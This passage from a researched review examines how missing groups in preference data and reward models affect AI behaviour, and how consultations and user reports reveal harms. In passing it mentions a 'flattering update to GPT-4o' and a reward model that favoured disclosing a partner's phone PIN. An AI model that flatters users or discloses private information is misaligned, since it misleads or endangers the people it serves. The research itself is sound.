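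agreement with group 1 = answers matching group 1 / answers matching either group

If a model reflected its data, a group with 30% of the examples would get an agreement score of 0.3. When answering directly, all three models exaggerated the imbalance on questions that the training data covered, so the group scored below 0.3. This happened for party, education and religion. Asking the models to reason before answering kept the scores close to the group's share. On questions that the data did not cover, the models still shifted towards the larger group, but less strongly.

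Later training may not correct an early imbalance. Liu and colleagues first trained versions of one model to favour Democrats or Republicans to different degrees, then trained them further on balanced data. Imitating balanced example answers removed the lean, but direct preference optimization mostly left it in place, and undoing a strong lean took a clear majority of examples from the other side. A developer who finds a group missing from the example answers therefore can't assume that a representative preference dataset will make up for it. Smaller models trained on a biased model's outputs also picked up its lean, even when those outputs contained no opinion questions.

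This is good evidence about how an imbalance affects training, because the researchers controlled its exact size. The effect would probably be weaker with real groups, because every example from a group repeated its majority view, whereas real members disagree with one another, and because the researchers selected only questions that divided the groups.

### Testing finished reward models by dialect

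Outsiders usually cannot retrain a model, but they can test a published reward model with two versions of the same text. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) did this for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. The study used 1,843 items from RewardBench, a public test in which a reward model should give the better of two answers the higher score. Software rewrote the prompts and answers into the dialect, using grammar and pronunciation rules that its speakers had checked.

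All 17 reward models were less accurate on the rewritten items, by four percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but it scored the answer higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The researchers also compared the scores for the two versions of each answer. Every reward model favoured mainstream English, often by a wide margin. But on 2,365 pairs written or translated by people, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two had no clear preference. Part of the apparent bias may be a reaction to awkward machine-made text, since reviewers had rated the naturalness of one tool's output at only 3 out of 5. The human-written pairs are also limited as evidence, because most were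 social media posts with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score. The drop in accuracy is more worrying than the preference for one dialect, but it also depends on the machine translations.

When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models still preferred a reply in mainstream English. Whether this is a fault depends on what speakers of the dialect want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers found a chatbot that used the dialect less desirable than one that used standard English.

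*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found a less consistent pattern in a similar test. It gave ten newer reward models the same reasoning problems in both varieties, with the same correct answer after each version. Eight of the ten scored the two versions differently on average, but the direction depended on the task. Standard English scored higher on problems about algorithms, the African American variety scored higher on logic and planning, and all the effects were small. The two studies measured different things, because Mire and colleagues rewrote the answers as well as the questions. Together they support the conclusion that dialect affects reward scores, but not that reward models always score the African American variety lower.

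Neither study shows that missing raters caused the problem. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the preference datasets and suggest this as a partial explanation. But Elle found that language models were already worse at predicting text in the dialect before any preference training, so recruiting more speakers as raters might not close the gap. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) also links the content of alignment data to model behaviour. Alignment training affected marginalised groups unevenly in simulated hiring decisions. Of the traits studied, disability came up least in the alignment data of the only model family with fully open training data. With so few groups and one dataset, other explanations remain possible.

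### Comparing reward models with opinion polls

Outsiders can also test whose opinions a reward model favours. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven reward models to score every possible answer to hundreds of US survey questions, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely the results matched people's answers overall depended mostly on the model. The groups ranked in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean an identical order). People from the American South and people with less formal education were among the best matched.

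This consistency suggests that switching reward models would not necessarily help the groups at the bottom. It doesn't show who the raters were, because a reward model can match a group's survey answers due to the text it learned from before any rater was involved, or because it favours certain wordings.

### What a comparison needs

A fair test of leaving out a group needs at least three sets of training runs: one with all raters, one without the group, and one without an equal number of randomly chosen raters. The third set controls for the loss of data that comes with removing any raters.

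Each set also needs several training runs, because random choices, such as the order of the examples, make each run produce a slightly different model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that this variation was about twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually quote. If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer would need six or seven runs on each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.5-point effect, and more than 60 to have the same chance of detecting a 1-point effect.

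Even a well-run comparison can miss a group's absence if an earlier step has already removed its influence. If dog handlers make up 2% of the raters and a majority vote settles every item, deleting their votes may change almost no labels. The models trained with and without them would then be nearly identical, although the handlers' view is missing from both. The developer should run the comparison on individual votes and ask handlers to judge the resulting models' answers to questions about dogs.

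If no handler rated anything, the data with handlers and the data without them are the same, so they can't be compared. Simulated handlers would show only how the simulation affects training. Tests of finished models also need input from the group. Mire and colleagues needed speakers of African American Language to check their translation rules, and Elle needed survey answers from every group. A developer who suspects that handlers are missing can recruit some, collect their ratings and train with and without them, but can't do this for a group that nobody has thought of.

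## What people foresee before release and what use reveals

A developer can find concerns its staff have missed by asking people before release what a system might do to them, or by collecting complaints once people are using it. Asking in advance can prevent harm, but it relies on people imagining the effects. Complaints come from experience, but only after something has gone wrong, and they leave out anyone who doesn't complain.

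### Asking people to imagine harms

Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, surveyed 295 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers from five ethnic categories and two age bands. They described a fictional "Tech-X", much like the chatbots and image generators of the time, and a far more capable version five to ten years later. Participants listed tasks it could do and picked the one it would change most. They then answered questions about that use:

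- What good would it do, and who would benefit most?
- What harm could come from misuse or unintended effects, and what harm if the technology worked badly?
- Who would suffer most, and how serious would it be?
- What would people lose or gain if nobody developed it?
- Should anyone develop it?

When asked about misuse, 35% of participants described social or psychological harm, such as manipulation, misinformation or damage to mental health, and 33% described economic harm. When asked about poor performance, 34% described economic harm and 30% physical harm.

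Mun and colleagues compared these answers with an expert list of AI's social impacts. Participants raised some harms that the list lacked or covered in less detail, including distrust of AI, stalled progress and distrust of institutions, as when patients lose faith in doctors who rely on faulty AI. Experts paid more attention to AI's environmental harm and to the people who label its data. Fewer than 2% of participants mentioned environmental harm in answer to either question. People using an AI product don't see its environmental harm or the people who label its data, which may explain why few participants thought of them.

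The comparison is loose because nobody asked a panel of experts the same questions. The smaller percentages are also uncertain, because GPT-4 classified about three quarters of the answers and its agreement with the researchers ranged from moderate to very good.

The harm people expected from not developing the technology predicted their final opinion better than the harm they expected from developing it. One participant, for example, worried that immigrants would lose help with translation. A consultation that asks only about dangers can therefore miss groups that a refusal or a withheld feature would hurt.

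### Objections that do not predict harm

A follow-up, *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025), asked 197 people whether developers should build particular AI systems and what would change their minds. About half judged AI in five jobs, and the rest judged five personal health tools. The acceptance rates, converted from average scores, were 93% for a nutrition planner, 83% for an IT support specialist, 67% for a source of medical advice, 52% for a lawyer and 38% for an elementary school teacher.

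Acceptance also depended on who answered. For the five jobs, participants who were not men were about 24 percentage points less likely than men to accept a use, after controlling for other traits. Participants who frequently experienced discrimination were about 18 points less likely to accept one, though that result is weaker and could be a false positive from testing many traits on 100 people. People who often used generative AI were more accepting. Anthropic's public consultation, which screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, may therefore have excluded some sceptics.

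Most participants argued from costs and benefits, but 30% of the reasons given about the AI teacher appealed to a rule, for example that children need a human being. Improving the system's performance would not answer that objection. The objection is also unlikely to appear in reports of harm after release, because the system could work exactly as intended and still break the rule.

### Rules from under-served groups

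To hear from groups that a general survey may barely reach, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, held eight online focus groups with 44 people from four communities in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Their process had four stages:

1. Experts on hate speech listed themes relevant to each community. A language model generated conversations on these themes, and the researchers selected ambiguous ones.
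2. Participants rated the chatbot's replies, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator and rated them again.
3. Two researchers turned the comments into rules and merged similar ones, which left 38.
4. Outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said.

The researchers then sorted these rules, and those of three developers, into ten categories by subject. The table shows how each set divides among seven of them. Sparrow was an earlier Google DeepMind chatbot.

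| Subject of the rule | Communities | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humility | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Factual accuracy | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Honesty about itself | 11% | 16% | 21% | 0% |
| Human rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

Participants' comments show what the broad labels meant to them. In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship, and the chatbot replied that five years in industry meant the user was no longer underprivileged. One participant wanted the chatbot to admit that it couldn't judge this and refer the user to someone who could. An African American participant called an answer about unequal access to computers only partly correct because it left out the poorer services that states provide to Black schools.

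The developers' rules covered some subjects that the focus groups did not, including privacy and, in Claude's case, risks to humanity's survival. But the focus groups were all about harmful speech towards the four communities, so participants had little opportunity to raise anything else. Bergman and colleagues partly allowed for this by asking the first group from each community what was missing and using the answers to prepare for the second.

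The study is good evidence that discussion brings out detail missing from developers' rules. It is weaker evidence that the concerns are specific to these communities, since no comparison group discussed the same conversations. Huang and colleagues' general sample of Americans also asked for impartiality. Anthropic has since replaced the Claude rules used in the study, so some of the gaps may have closed.

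Participants can also choose the topics. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and professionals from India talk freely with a history assistant, label the values in its replies and discuss the labels. The Indian group brought up colonial rule and Kashmir, while the MIT group brought up the American South and the assassination of Malcolm X. Both groups used the label "bias", but the Indian group mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT group mostly meant racial and cultural framing. Merging the labels without reading the discussions would have hidden that difference. The pilot shows the method can work, but neither group was representative or chosen for being under-served.

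### Testing whether a group reports more harm than expected

After release, people can report harm that no consultation predicted. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, designed a test that uses such reports to find groups that a system harms more than others. It compares two shares:

reporting ratio = group's share of reports / group's share of users

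If everyone harmed is equally likely to report it, and nobody files a false report, this ratio equals the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Unequal willingness to report can hide a real difference or create a false one. Suppose an assistant has 100,000 users, of whom 5,000 (5%) are dog handlers. Bad advice harms 2% of the other users, and a tenth of those harmed report it.

| Situation | Handlers harmed | Reports from handlers | Reports from others | Reporting ratio |
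|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers suffer harm twice as often and are equally willing to report | 200 | 20 | 190 | 1.9 |
| Handlers suffer harm twice as often but are half as willing to report | 200 | 10 | 190 | 1.0 |
| Handlers suffer harm equally often but are twice as willing to report | 100 | 20 | 190 | 1.9 |

The reports in the first and third rows are identical, so no analysis of them can show which situation is real. In the second row, handlers suffer twice as much harm, but the test finds nothing.

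Dai and colleagues deal with over-reporting by setting a limit on it:

group's relative rate of harm ≥ reporting ratio / b

Here b is the largest factor by which the group's reports per harm could exceed the average. If an auditor is confident that b is no higher than 1.25, a ratio of 1.9 means handlers suffer harm at least 1.5 times as often as the average user. In the third row, b is actually 1.9, so the apparent difference disappears. The formula doesn't account for under-reporting, so a low ratio is not evidence that a group is safe. To estimate willingness to report, a developer could ask a random sample of users whether the system had harmed them and whether they had reported it.

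Handlers could also file an unusually high number of reports by chance. If they filed 5% of reports on average, they would file 20 or more out of 210 less than 1% of the time. Twenty reports would therefore be convincing if the auditor tested only handlers and checked only once. Dai and colleagues' test allows an auditor to check after every report, and divides the permitted risk of a false alarm among all the groups. With 115 groups and a total risk of 10%, each group's limit would be below 0.1%, so 20 reports would not be enough.

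The test was first tried on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With a threshold of twice the expected share, three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, which would have been in February or March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk.

The second trial used real mortgage decisions from 2019 but simulated who would complain. Harm meant being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The researchers' preferred version needed roughly 400 to 640 reports to flag a first group at a threshold of 1.2, and about 4,600 to 16,400 at 1.8. The groups it flagged had suffered more harm, but in one simulation a faster version flagged groups whose risk was on average only 5% above normal.

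Neither trial involved a chatbot, and the test would be harder to apply to one. Vaccination records show who received a vaccine, but few developers know what share of their users work with dogs. Reports would also have to record the relevant trait. A count of users would leave out people affected by someone else's use. A person who gets a secular answer to a question about grief may be disappointed but not think of it as a harm to report.

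Public collections of incidents have a further bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 reported incidents involving children and AI, warns that reporting favours sudden events that fit a lawsuit or a news story over slow, private or familiar harms. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many reporting systems have had little wider effect because nobody combines the reports to look for patterns.

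### What users wrote on a forum

People also describe their experiences without filing a report. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, written between December 2022 and November 2025. They used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues applied to preference data, to find recurring subjects, then tracked each subject's share of posts.

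Posts about basic use and about the future of AI became less common, while privacy concerns grew. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support also rose, from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025, and posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both began to climb around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but other product changes came at about the same time, so the timing does not prove that GPT-4o was the cause.

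About 20% of the posts about therapy alone described a positive effect on the writer's life, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Posts about therapy alone were also about twice as likely as the average post to mention privacy. Posts about companionship rarely mentioned privacy but often complained that the model had got worse. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of the following week's complaints about the change involved emotional support or attachment. OpenAI has estimated that these topics make up only about 2% of ChatGPT messages, so how often people use a product for something is a poor guide to how much it matters to them.

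Dai and colleagues also designed a monitor that raises an alert when discussion of a subject grows significantly. Run on the old posts, it would have raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, about six months before a flattering update to GPT-4o drew wide public attention. This result is encouraging but somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers already knew that therapy mattered when they chose to track it. When the monitor used subjects learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, it raised no alert, because those subjects represented therapy too poorly.

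Other studies of Reddit have found related concerns. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) identified five, including delusion, addiction and unsupervised psychological support. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) sorts 18 months of posts by type of harm and notes that many are routine usability complaints, which a monitor has to separate from more serious problems.

Like other open reporting, a forum cannot show how common a concern is. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, so if older users have a different problem, it may never appear there. Posts also seldom include reliable demographic details.

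### Checking predictions against what happened

Emotional reliance comes closest to allowing a comparison between predictions and experience. Mun and colleagues' participants, who answered before GPT-4o came out, mentioned mental harm, overreliance and social isolation. One thought AI could relieve loneliness, a benefit that many forum users later described. But the participants were imagining a fictional technology. OpenAI discussed emotional reliance in its safety report on GPT-4o, but published the report in August 2024, three months after the model's release. The company had therefore identified the concern before the forum monitor would have raised an alert. The forum added evidence that the behaviour was growing.

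*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) makes a broader comparison of the risks that developers report with 967 risks from researchers' frameworks and 869 recorded incidents. This can show which kinds of harm appear in one source but are rare or absent in another, but not whether a prediction about a particular system came true. No published study appears to have tested a group's predictions against later reports about the same system.

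Such a study would need three panels of equal size: members of an affected group, members of the general public and the developer's staff. Each panel would try the system before release and write down which harms it expected, for whom and how often. The researchers would seal these predictions. After release, they would survey random samples of users and affected non-users, and collect voluntary reports. People who did not know which panel had made each prediction would then match the predictions to the harms, using rules fixed in advance.

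Suppose the surveys and reports reveal 40 kinds of harm, of which the staff had predicted 22, or 55%. If the affected group predicted eight that the staff missed, consulting it would raise coverage to 75%. But if the general public predicted five that the staff missed, much of that gain could come simply from asking more people. Consulting the affected group instead of the general public would add three harms. To allow for luck, a full study would repeat the comparison with several panels of each kind.

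The researchers would also have to record how the developer responded to the predictions. If dog handlers warn that the assistant confuses a tug on the lead with a blow, and the developer fixes it, the harm never occurs, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm. The researchers could check such warnings by running a controlled test in which handlers judge answers from the version that the panels tried. They would need to keep that version, because developers often update or withdraw models within months.
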